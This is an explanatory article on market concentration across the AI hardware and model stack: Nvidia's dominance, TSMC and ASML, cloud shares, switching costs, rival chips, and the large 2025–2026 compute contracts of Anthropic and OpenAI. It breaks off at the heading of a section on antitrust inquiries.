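# Market concentration in AI chips and models as a governance and safety issue

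## Layers of the AI industry and how concentration is measured

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It is high in several layers of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI models, a single Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of them, three American companies rent out about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and a small group of developers trains the strongest models. Competition authorities worry about this mainly because customers with no alternative supplier tend to pay more and accept worse terms.

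Concentration can also both harm and help safety. If everyone relies on one system, or on systems built alike, a fault affects everyone and nobody has a different system for comparison. But a government can more easily restrict who gets powerful chips when only a few companies make them, and a handful of developers is easier to inspect than hundreds.

### The stack

The "stack" is the industry's word for the layers an AI service depends on, each buying from the one below. Chip manufacture is near the bottom. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running models. The most common kind is the graphics processor (GPU), which was first developed for video games and does many calculations in parallel. Making AI chips requires machines that print circuit patterns at nanometre scale, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed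 for the latest generations. Nikon and Canon make similar equipment but have not commercialised the necessary technique, extreme ultraviolet lithography, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

ASML's customers are the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is by far the largest, and its leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants. The fast memory that sits beside an AI chip also comes from a small group of companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

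Most companies that design AI chips don't own factories. Nvidia is the leading designer, and AMD is its closest rival. Part of Nvidia's strength comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its GPUs, which has in effect become the industry standard. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, mainly for their own data centres. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu do the same in China.

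Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. The three largest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, together took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Oracle and younger specialists such as CoreWeave also rent out AI computing.

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use that computing to train general-purpose models. Their business customers usually pay by use to access a model through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests. Some developers instead publish a model's trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run this "open-weight" model without asking the developer. The top layer is applications, which include chatbots, coding assistants and the many products that contain another company's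 model.

Suppose a lawyer asks a contract-review tool whether a lease allows subletting. The tool's maker adds instructions and the lease, then sends everything through an API to a model developer such as Anthropic. Anthropic's software passes the request to a data centre, perhaps one of Amazon's, where a group of chips runs the model and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Amazon or Nvidia may have designed those chips, and TSMC almost certainly made them using ASML's machines. If the answer is wrong, the cause might be a badly written instruction, a weakness in the model or a chip that miscalculated, but the lawyer sees only the tool's name and can't tell which.

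Suppliers are harder to replace at lower layers of the industry. The tool's maker can send its requests to a different model after some rewriting and testing. Anthropic needs a good deal of engineering to move its model to a different kind of chip. TSMC cannot replace ASML, at least for its most advanced production.

### Market share and the concentration index

A firm's market share is its percentage of all sales in a market. To turn a list of shares into one number, the US competition agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

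HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and approaches zero when there are many tiny firms. Five equal firms give 2,000 and six give 1,667. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight. If one firm holds 81% of a market, roughly Nvidia's estimated share of GPUs for AI, it contributes 81² = 6,561 points by itself. The remaining 19% would add only 361 points if a single rival held all of it, and 19 if nineteen rivals held 1% each.

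For comparison, the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it shares with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), classes a market as "highly concentrated" above 1,800 points. A single firm with a share above about 42% is enough to put a market over that threshold. The 1,800 figure dates from 1982. The agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it in the 2023 guidelines. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the FTC confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remained in force. The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026), a guide to merger law from July 2026, says the agencies still use them but could revise them later.

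The threshold applies only to mergers. The agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it leaves the market above 1,800 points and adds more than 100, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points, so the 81% firm would trigger the presumption by buying a rival with 1% of the market (2 × 81 × 1 = 162). The test would not apply if the firm had reached 81% by selling more chips than anyone else. The index also doesn't change when a firm buys a supplier or customer, because the two were not competing for the same sales.

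The result also depends heavily on how the market is defined. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of worldwide foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC with 5.4%. With the smaller foundries included, the index is roughly 5,350, nearly all of it from TSMC's share. But those revenues also cover chips for phones, cars and televisions. For AI accelerators alone, the index is about 9,800 if the 99% figure is taken at face value.

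Cloud computing, by contrast, very likely falls below the Herfindahl-Hirschman index's 1,800-point threshold for a "highly concentrated" market, even though three firms hold most of it. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* put Amazon at 28%, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 14% in the fourth quarter of 2025, which together contribute 1,421 points. The other 37% probably adds little. CoreWeave had just entered the top ten with slightly more than 1% of the market, so most of the remaining providers must be small. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* nevertheless names cloud provision, along with GPUs, as an example of a structurally concentrated market, because of the huge fixed costs and early-mover advantages. An index of current shares does not directly measure either of these.

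### Bargaining power

A customer is directly affected by its own bargaining power rather than by the concentration index. Bargaining power is a party's ability to get better terms, and it depends on how good that party's next-best alternative is.

In a hypothetical example, a cloud company expects an AI chip to earn it 50,000 dollars over the chip's life, before subtracting the chip's price. If supplier A is the only seller, the company is better off buying at any price below 50,000 dollars than going without. Supplier B then offers a slower chip that would earn the company 40,000 dollars and costs 20,000. Because the company could make 20,000 dollars by buying from B, A can charge no more than 30,000. B's entry improves the company's position by up to 20,000 dollars a chip, even if the company never buys from B.

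That assumes the company can switch to B's chip at no cost. Usually there is a switching cost, which is the money, time and rewritten software needed to change supplier. If it comes to 15,000 dollars a chip, B's offer is worth only 5,000 to the company, and A's ceiling rises from 30,000 to 45,000. The switching cost removes three-quarters of the effect B's chip has on A's price, even though the chip is as good and as cheap as before.

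A rival supplier must also have chips to deliver. If it can fill only a tenth of an order, the customer can credibly threaten to move only that tenth. Supply is a current problem in AI hardware because rival chip designers often rely on the same foundry. TrendForce found that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre production lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. A rival therefore counts as a second source only if customers can actually obtain its product and use it in place of the main supplier's.

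Some customers take on switching costs in advance by multihoming, which means using several suppliers of the same thing at once. Their engineers have to maintain software for each supplier, and splitting orders may lose them volume discounts. But they can credibly threaten to move their business elsewhere, and they have a working system to fall back on when one supplier has an outage.

A firm can also build its own alternative to a supplier's product. Vertical integration is one firm's ownership of several layers of the stack, and Google is the clearest case. It designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. Its chips reduce its dependence on Nvidia, and according to the OECD study, custom designs can also save energy. However, a model developer that rents computing from Google is renting from a competitor.

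A firm that operates in more than one layer could foreclose rivals, which means shutting them out by denying or worsening their access to something they need. A cloud company might give its own model team the newest chips and make everyone else wait, or bundle its model with software that customers already have, making it harder for rival developers to reach them. A firm able to do this may still lack the incentive, because turning rivals away means giving up what they would have paid. It gains only if it wins back more than that in the layer where it competes with them.

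Firms can also be tied together without one owning the other outright. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its primary training partner. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and has agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave leaves unsold through 2032. ASML holds a stake in the French developer Mistral. Market shares don't reflect these deals, though each can affect who gets chips or computing when supplies run short, and on what terms.

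### Why a high share does not settle the matter

A firm can hold 81% of a market because it has locked customers in or because it makes the best product and customers keep choosing it, and market share alone does not distinguish between the two. In the second case, high profits reward the firm's innovation and encourage other firms to innovate. The OECD also notes that collusion is typically less likely where market shares are very unequal, especially if the leader can already earn lawful monopoly profits from its innovations.

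Regulators therefore ask whether a market is contestable, meaning that new entrants could take business from the leader. A dominant firm has to behave rather like a firm with competitors if it expects to lose its customers within a year of raising prices or letting quality slip. The OECD brief treats contestability over time as the critical issue, more than concentration at any given moment, and says that contestability requires low switching costs, limited gatekeeping and no exclusionary conduct.

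By that standard, the layers differ considerably. Language models look fairly contestable so far. The number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD also tracks which developers offer the best performance available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight over three years, and developers typically stayed in that group for only a few months. The chip market is harder to enter. A newcomer faces high fixed costs and long development times, and its potential customers already have years of software written for another company's hardware.

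In chip manufacture, the two measures can give different results. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Rivals can therefore challenge TSMC on technology. But those chips were Intel's and Samsung's own products, for laptops and phones, and in the following quarter TSMC's share of foundry revenue was 72.5% while Samsung's fell. Being first with a process does not give a company the capacity, or the trust of outside designers, that it needs to take over large orders for AI chips.

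Waiting to see whether entrants succeed is also risky. According to the OECD brief, early intervention may hamper innovation, but by the time of a late intervention the leader may be too entrenched for a remedy to work.

### A second system as a check on the first

Besides affecting prices, competition between AI systems lets users who doubt one system's answer put the same question to another and compare. The comparison can expose a fault in the first system only if the second does not have the same fault.

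The lawyer's firm might run 100 questions about leases through two models that each get ten wrong. If they get different questions wrong, they will disagree on twenty, and a person who checks those twenty will find every mistake, though the disagreement alone does not show which model is right. If they give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, they will never disagree, and all ten mistakes will go through, apparently confirmed by a second opinion. Researchers have measured how often real pairs of models make the same mistakes, and the results fall between these two extremes.

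Market shares are a poor guide to whether competing products will fail in the same way. Ten developers with 10% of the market each would produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of only 1,000, but if they had all trained on much the same text in much the same way, their models might well make many of the same mistakes. Two competing chips can also share a defect that arose in the foundry that made both. Conversely, in a market with an index of 9,800, a rival with 1% could give a customer an adequate check on the leader's product, provided the two products fail in different ways and the customer can afford to run both.

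## Buying AI chips from Nvidia or its rivals

A company that wants to train or run a large AI model usually looks first at Nvidia's chips, because most AI software already works on them. Google, Amazon and AMD sell or rent out alternatives, and a few very large buyers pay for their own designs. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, partly for Nvidia's chips and partly for its rivals'. These contracts give some evidence of how much a second supplier improves a customer's terms, and of which customers can get one.

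### Nvidia's share of the market

Most estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chips fall between 70% and 86%, according to SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*. SentiSense attributes a figure near 81% for 2026 to the research firm IDC. Carter (2026), in *Nvidia holds 92% AI data center share amid $700B buildout*, attributes a figure of 92% for 2025 to IDC. Both report IDC's work second-hand and describe the market in different words, so the gap between the figures doesn't mean Nvidia lost eleven points in a year.

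Much of the variation in estimates of Nvidia's market share comes from what analysts count. If Nvidia ships 70 of every 100 AI chips at 30,000 dollars each, and the other 30 are worth 12,000 dollars each, Nvidia's share of this market is 70% by units and 85% by revenue. If cloud companies designed half of those other 30 chips for their own data centres, an analyst might leave them out because they were never sold, which would raise Nvidia's share of revenue to 92%.

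For questions about bargaining power, it makes more sense to include the chips that cloud companies make for themselves. A cloud company that uses its own chips buys fewer from Nvidia, and it can also rent its chips to outsiders. These companies are also Nvidia's main customers. The largest cloud operators accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

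China's market also differs greatly from the worldwide one. IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped there in 2025, with 55% from Nvidia, 41% from Chinese companies and 4% from AMD, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000. US export controls had cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's best products, and Beijing was pushing them towards domestic ones, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

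### What Nvidia's profit margin shows

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods, so goods that Nvidia sells for $100 cost it about $25 to produce on average. Research, salaries and other operating expenses took another $9.2 billion out of $115.8 billion in revenue, which left an operating profit of 67% of revenue. The gross margin was 75.0% in each of the previous two quarters and 73.4% in the same quarter a year earlier.

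A company with close competitors seldom keeps margins this high for long, so they are good evidence that Nvidia can charge far more than its production costs. They are weaker evidence of the reason, which could be lock-in or a better product, as with a high market share, or a shortage in which buyers bid up the price of limited supply. The gross margin is also an average over chips, switches and complete systems, and over all customers, so the largest buyers may pay much less than the smallest. If Nvidia rewards a customer by investing in it, the gross margin doesn't change.

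Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. That is below the mid-70s target that Nvidia's managers set for the fiscal year in November 2025, when they were already dealing with higher memory costs, according to Alpha Spread. A fall from 74.8% to 71.5% would mean that average prices had dropped by about 12% if production costs stayed the same, or that costs had risen by about 13% if prices stayed the same. Customers with more bargaining power would push prices down, while more expensive memory or the launch of a new product generation would push costs up, and the margin alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

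### What ties a buyer to Nvidia

Buyers' oldest tie to Nvidia is software. Dividing work among the parallel calculations on an Nvidia GPU requires CUDA, which includes extensions to ordinary programming languages, a compiler that translates code for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for operations such as multiplying matrices. Most AI researchers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries, so they don't use CUDA directly. But developers who need more speed write their own "kernels", small programs that carry out one operation on the chip, and tune them to a particular generation of hardware. After several years, these developers have a large stock of code that runs well only on Nvidia's chips.

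Before engineers can port a workload to another company's chip, the software framework it uses, such as PyTorch, has to support that chip. According to The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI*, Google is working on PyTorch support for its tensor processing units (TPUs) and on connecting them to vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users. The core compiler in Google's TPU software remains proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out why something runs slowly.

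The engineers then rewrite the custom kernels. They also have to change how they spread the model over many chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one. The Decoder notes that Nvidia's systems typically link 64 to 72 chips closely, while Google links far larger groups. A way of dividing the model that suits one arrangement may leave chips idle in the other.

Engineers then have to test the model. Chips round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so the same model gives slightly different results on each. Engineers have to tell harmless differences from real faults, and running one model on several kinds of chip has itself caused faults.

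The last step is tuning, which can determine whether the move was worthwhile. As a rule of thumb, an Nvidia GPU in training reaches only about 30% of its theoretical peak speed, according to *TPUv7*, a study by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). Suppose a rival chip has the same peak speed and costs 30% less to run, but the newly ported software reaches only 20% of the peak. Each unit of useful work then costs about 5% more than before (0.7 × 30/20 = 1.05), and the buyer has also paid to port the software.

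Nvidia's networking equipment also ties buyers to the company. During training, chips constantly exchange partial results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Nvidia sells a fast link called NVLink to join the chips in a rack, and switches to join the racks. In the quarter to October 2025, its networking revenue was $8.2 billion, up 162% from a year earlier, while its chip revenue rose by 56%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. By early 2026 Nvidia was also the largest supplier of Ethernet switches for data centres, according to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026). Selling the whole system has technical advantages, but it also means that a buyer can't replace one Nvidia GPU with a TPU without replacing the rack, including its switches and cables.

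The third tie appears when chips are scarce and Nvidia decides who gets them first. Nvidia has acknowledged favouring customers that it thinks will put the chips to use quickly, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). This is a defensible way to ration, since idle chips are of no use to anyone. But a customer considering a rival's chips may fear losing its place in the queue, whether or not Nvidia would punish it, and antitrust authorities have asked about this. Patel and colleagues argue that the specialist cloud companies in which Nvidia has invested, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, have a notable incentive to avoid TPUs and AMD's chips altogether. Such a company has to choose between renting out TPUs and securing the newest Nvidia systems.

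### TPUs, Trainium, AMD and custom designs

Google put its first TPUs into production in 2016 and used them mostly for its own services. It began renting them to cloud customers in 2018 and selling complete TPU systems for other companies' data centres in 2025. Patel and colleagues put the peak speed of the 2025 generation, Ironwood, about 10% below that of Nvidia's GB200. They estimate that an outside customer could still rent Ironwood for up to 30% less per hour, counting the cost of the whole system over its life. Broadcom helps design and supply the TPU and earns a large margin from Google for doing so, though a much smaller one than Nvidia's.

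Later measurements show a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis' *TPU InferenceX Full Steam* puts the cost of running a model on a TPU about 19% below that on Nvidia's B200 and 34% below that on its B300 when each user gets answers at the same speed. The TPU was slower than Nvidia's chips on most measures of raw performance, so its advantage comes from its lower cost. These cost figures depend on SemiAnalysis' estimates of what buyers pay, since most contracts are private.

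Google trained its Gemini 3 model entirely on TPUs, and Anthropic trained its Opus 4.5 model on several kinds of hardware. These examples weaken the common argument, made by SentiSense among others, that CUDA's hold is strongest in training. SentiSense expects the cloud companies' own chips to compete mainly in inference, the everyday running of finished models. A developer with enough specialist engineers can train a leading model without CUDA, though CUDA may still prevent most others from doing so.

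The third generation of Amazon's Trainium chip, introduced in December 2025, has more than four times the computing power of the second and nearly four times the memory bandwidth, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). These are Amazon's comparisons with its own older chip, so they are of little use for judging Trainium against Nvidia's chips. Amazon mainly offers Trainium through its own cloud, so a customer who switches to it from Nvidia also becomes more dependent on Amazon.

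AMD is the most conventional second source, because it sells GPUs to anyone who wants to install them. Its programming platform, ROCm, is similar enough to CUDA that porting is usually easier than a move to TPUs. However, the advertised specifications can mislead buyers. Patel and colleagues describe tests designed to get the highest possible speed out of each chip. Nvidia's older Hopper chips reached about 80% of their advertised peak, its Blackwell chips somewhat over 70%, and AMD's MI300 series between 50% and 70%.

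The largest buyers can also commission their own chips. They decide what the chip should do well, and a company such as Broadcom turns that into a working design and arranges manufacturing. In October 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement of this kind with Broadcom for equipment that would draw 10 gigawatts of electrical power. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it would rely more on its own chips, also made with Broadcom. These projects reduce dependence on Nvidia, but several increase dependence on Broadcom.

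### The largest purchase agreements

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company had to describe them to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) give the main terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
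|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
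| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPU capacity | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not described; the sum depends on delivery, deployment and price |

The SpaceXAI capacity runs on Nvidia's chips. According to eido-askayo's *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Amazon is to supply up to 5 gigawatts in all, and Google and Broadcom are to supply 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs. Anthropic's first large TPU order, in October 2025, covered about a million chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of them from Broadcom for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion.

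Anthropic is also leasing chips for data centres that its partners will run on its behalf, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. Sean reports that Anthropic had signed for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure by early November 2026. That total excludes the estimated $125–150 billion for more TPU capacity. Some lower totals from October also exclude the chip leases.

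OpenAI's commitments are similar in size, but less is public about them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. This total includes every contract at its maximum value, so OpenAI may pay much less. AMD announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would install 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. In return, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as the installation proceeds and AMD's share price rises.

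AIStockWire counts only $65.2 billion for Meta, mainly because Meta prefers building its own data centres to renting. Meta designs chips for its own use, and in February 2026 it agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, with share rights much like OpenAI's. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues also identified Meta as a large customer for TPUs.

AMD was in effect willing to give up as much as a tenth of the company to win one customer. Suppliers make such offers when they need a famous buyer to prove that their product works. Part of the benefit of competition therefore goes to the first large customers to try the alternative, since a company that orders a few hundred chips isn't offered shares.

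### Did TPUs save OpenAI 30% on Nvidia's chips?

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia chips without installing any TPUs. If so, OpenAI got better terms from Nvidia because it could buy from a rival.

The saving they describe is not a lower price per chip. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia would rather invest in its largest customers than cut its prices, because lower prices would reduce its gross margin and frighten its shareholders. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, GamesBeat reported, and OpenAI was to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to Quiver Quantitative. That makes $10 billion of investment for each gigawatt. If the Nvidia equipment in a gigawatt costs roughly $33 billion, the investment would cover 30% of the bill. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, also tied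 the 30% to equity in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025). (The summary has OpenAI holding a stake in Nvidia, when the announced investment was the other way round.)

This arithmetic leaves out the OpenAI shares that Nvidia was to receive for its money. If other investors would have paid $10 billion for the same shares, OpenAI has raised capital but saved nothing on chips. If they would have paid only $7 billion, it has saved $3 billion, or 9% of a $33 billion bill. The full $10 billion would be a discount only if the shares were worthless. More plausibly, Nvidia's money let OpenAI raise more capital, or raise it faster, than it otherwise could. That is valuable, but nobody outside the companies can put a percentage on it.

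It is also unclear how much of the saving was due to TPUs. OpenAI was dealing with AMD and Broadcom in the same months. Even without rivals, Nvidia would have had reasons to finance a customer that planned to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips. "Already saved" was also premature, because the claim came within months of the announcement, when OpenAI could have installed little of the 10 gigawatts.

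The size of the discount is also surprising in theory. SemiAnalysis itself estimates that an outside customer can rent TPUs for up to 30% less than Nvidia's GB200. OpenAI would have had to rewrite and test its software before using them, so switching would have saved it less than the full difference in cost. A 30% discount would mean that switching was nearly free for OpenAI, or that Nvidia was paying for something besides OpenAI's decision to stay.

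Nvidia's accounts can't show whether it cut prices for some customers. A 30% cut for customers who make up a tenth of its sales would have lowered its overall gross margin only from 75% to about 74.2%, a change that could easily have other causes.

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that Nvidia gives its largest customers financial help in connection with their purchases. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, on the same day Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that Nvidia also backs large debts that OpenAI takes on to build data centres, and that OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips in return. Having alternatives to Nvidia probably helped both developers get such terms. The 30% figure is best treated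 as an upper estimate from analysts who had not published the contracts.

### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in spreading its work over several kinds of chip. Its October 2026 filing describes software that assigns each task to TPUs, Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs or AMD's, whichever suits the task best. Building this software took "years of significant investment", according to passages that Forlini quotes. The software lowers Anthropic's costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

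The same filing describes how Anthropic still depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing, hold shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and that they may learn enough about its business and computing requirements to inform their own competitive strategies. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that any of this has happened. But Anthropic is spending over $125 billion in rent on Anthropic Direct, and says one purpose of the project is to rely less on its competitors.

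Some of the money Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic depends on its computing contracts. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more, Zinner reports. Anthropic can draw on the additional money only if it meets revenue targets and conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion portions that become available as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

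The Amazon arrangement gives Anthropic a financial incentive to keep using Trainium. If Anthropic moved work to another chip and fell short of the agreed capacity, it could lose access to cheap financing, on top of owing the minimum payment. Switching therefore costs more than rewriting the software.

Broadcom's financing has a similar effect because Anthropic can't take it in cash and spend it on another company's chips. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic instead of cash rent for its chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, and the rate for new notes rises to 13% if Anthropic is in breach. At 9%, $1 billion in rent left unpaid for five years would grow into a debt of about $1.56 billion.

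The contracts limit the investors' formal control. Amazon's stake may not exceed 12% and Google's may not exceed 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. Most of the non-voting shares belong to strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google and Amazon therefore have little say in electing directors, and their influence comes mostly from what they supply.

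These investments also arguably made the chip market more competitive. Patel and colleagues write that Google invested early in Anthropic to get TPUs used outside Google. Anthropic then showed that an outside developer could train a leading model on TPUs, which made them a more credible option for other developers. Without Google's and Amazon's money, Anthropic might have bought mostly Nvidia chips. The investments gave buyers more choice among chip designers and tied Anthropic more closely to two of its rivals.

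By signing the contracts, Anthropic also gave up some of the bargaining power it had gained from multihoming. Before, it could play Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia off against one another. Now it owes three of them at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, or roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. Its own customers have made few such commitments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If demand fell, Anthropic could move work from one chip to another, but it would still have to pay for both. The SpaceXAI contracts are the exception, possibly because they cover rented Nvidia chips, which another tenant could use without rewriting much software.

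### Who can afford a second source

The cost of porting software to a new chip is mostly fixed, so large developers have more to gain from switching. Suppose a developer must spend $50 million on engineering to move its software to a new chip and keep it working there for a year, and the new chip is 20% cheaper to use. A developer that moves $10 billion of annual computing spending saves $2 billion before engineering costs, while one that moves $250 million saves $50 million and breaks even. A start-up that moves $5 million saves only $1 million, far less than the engineering costs.

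According to TBPN's summary of the Patel interview, the outside market for Google's TPUs is roughly ten sophisticated customers. Buyers who install TPUs themselves need special racks three times the standard width and people who know Google's software. Anthropic had hired several former Google specialists. Patel and colleagues write that weak software support is a problem only for "small and/or lazy users", but most companies that use AI are small in this sense.

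A smaller buyer can still benefit indirectly. It can rent TPUs or Trainium chips by the hour, without special racks, if its software is simple enough to run on them with little change. More often, it uses a model through an API and leaves the choice of chip and the porting to the model's developer. It then gains from cheaper chips if competition forces developers to pass on the savings. It can't control whether they do, and it can't use the existence of TPUs to negotiate with Nvidia, because it buys nothing from Nvidia.

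Large buyers' deals can make things worse for small ones by reserving future capacity, which leaves suppliers with less to sell to anyone else. According to AIStockWire, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts that it tracks. Big advance orders also give suppliers the confidence to build more, so later buyers may find more capacity than they otherwise would, but small buyers have to wait while the factories are full.

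### Shared factories and shared memory

Buying from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon doesn't give a customer four independent supply chains. TSMC makes both Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and has made chips for Amazon's data centres too. An earthquake, a blockade or a contaminated production line in Taiwan could stop deliveries of all of them.

The designs also share TSMC's packaging lines. A modern AI chip has processor and memory parts side by side on a thin base layer with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its process for assembling them CoWoS. Its capacity is measured in wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once. SentiSense puts that capacity at about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 75,000 at the end of 2025, with a target of 125,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC was still fully sold out despite this expansion.

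These packages use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several memory chips so that the processor can read data much faster than from ordinary memory. Micron, one of the three main HBM makers, said it had sold its entire output for 2026. Google's Ironwood TPU and Nvidia's GB200 use the same generation and amount of HBM, so a shortage holds back both companies' production.

When packaging and memory are both sold out, a rival designer can make more chips in response to Nvidia's high prices only by taking production capacity from another company. Suppose TSMC can package a million AI chips in a quarter and Nvidia has booked 700,000 of them. If Google wants another 100,000 TPUs, then Nvidia, AMD or Amazon must make 100,000 fewer chips, assuming the chips are similar in size. Customers get more designs to choose from, but the total number of chips stays the same. As designers bid against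 each other for packaging and memory, some of the profit moves from Nvidia to TSMC and the memory makers rather than to customers.

Nvidia is well placed to compete for parts because it can commit money long in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Reserving so many parts protects Nvidia's customers from delays and may persuade suppliers to build new factories. It can also leave fewer parts for competitors, even if Nvidia doesn't intend that.

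Signs of strain also appeared elsewhere in 2026. IDC attributed part of the first-quarter growth in office-network switch sales to rising component prices. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, as Sean notes. There is less direct evidence on HBM prices because suppliers and chip designers negotiate them privately. Nvidia's lower margin forecast is consistent with higher memory prices but doesn't prove that they rose.

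More chips would not always be enough. Patel and colleagues found in late 2025 that Google's main obstacle to installing TPUs was getting enough electrical power, even though it controlled its chip supply better than other cloud companies did. Google could take up to three years to agree terms with a new data-centre supplier, and it turned instead to former cryptocurrency miners, who already had large power connections. Nvidia's customers were also looking for sites and electricity in the same places.

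Buying chips from different designers still protects a customer against some failures. A flaw in Nvidia's compiler won't affect a model that runs on TPUs, and a dispute with Nvidia won't stop deliveries from Google. To get similar protection against trouble at TSMC, designers would need another foundry that could make their most advanced chips in large numbers. Moving a design to Samsung or Intel means substantially reworking it for a different manufacturing process, which takes engineers and time that designers are already short of.

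## Antitrust inquiries into Nvidia's conduct and acquisitions

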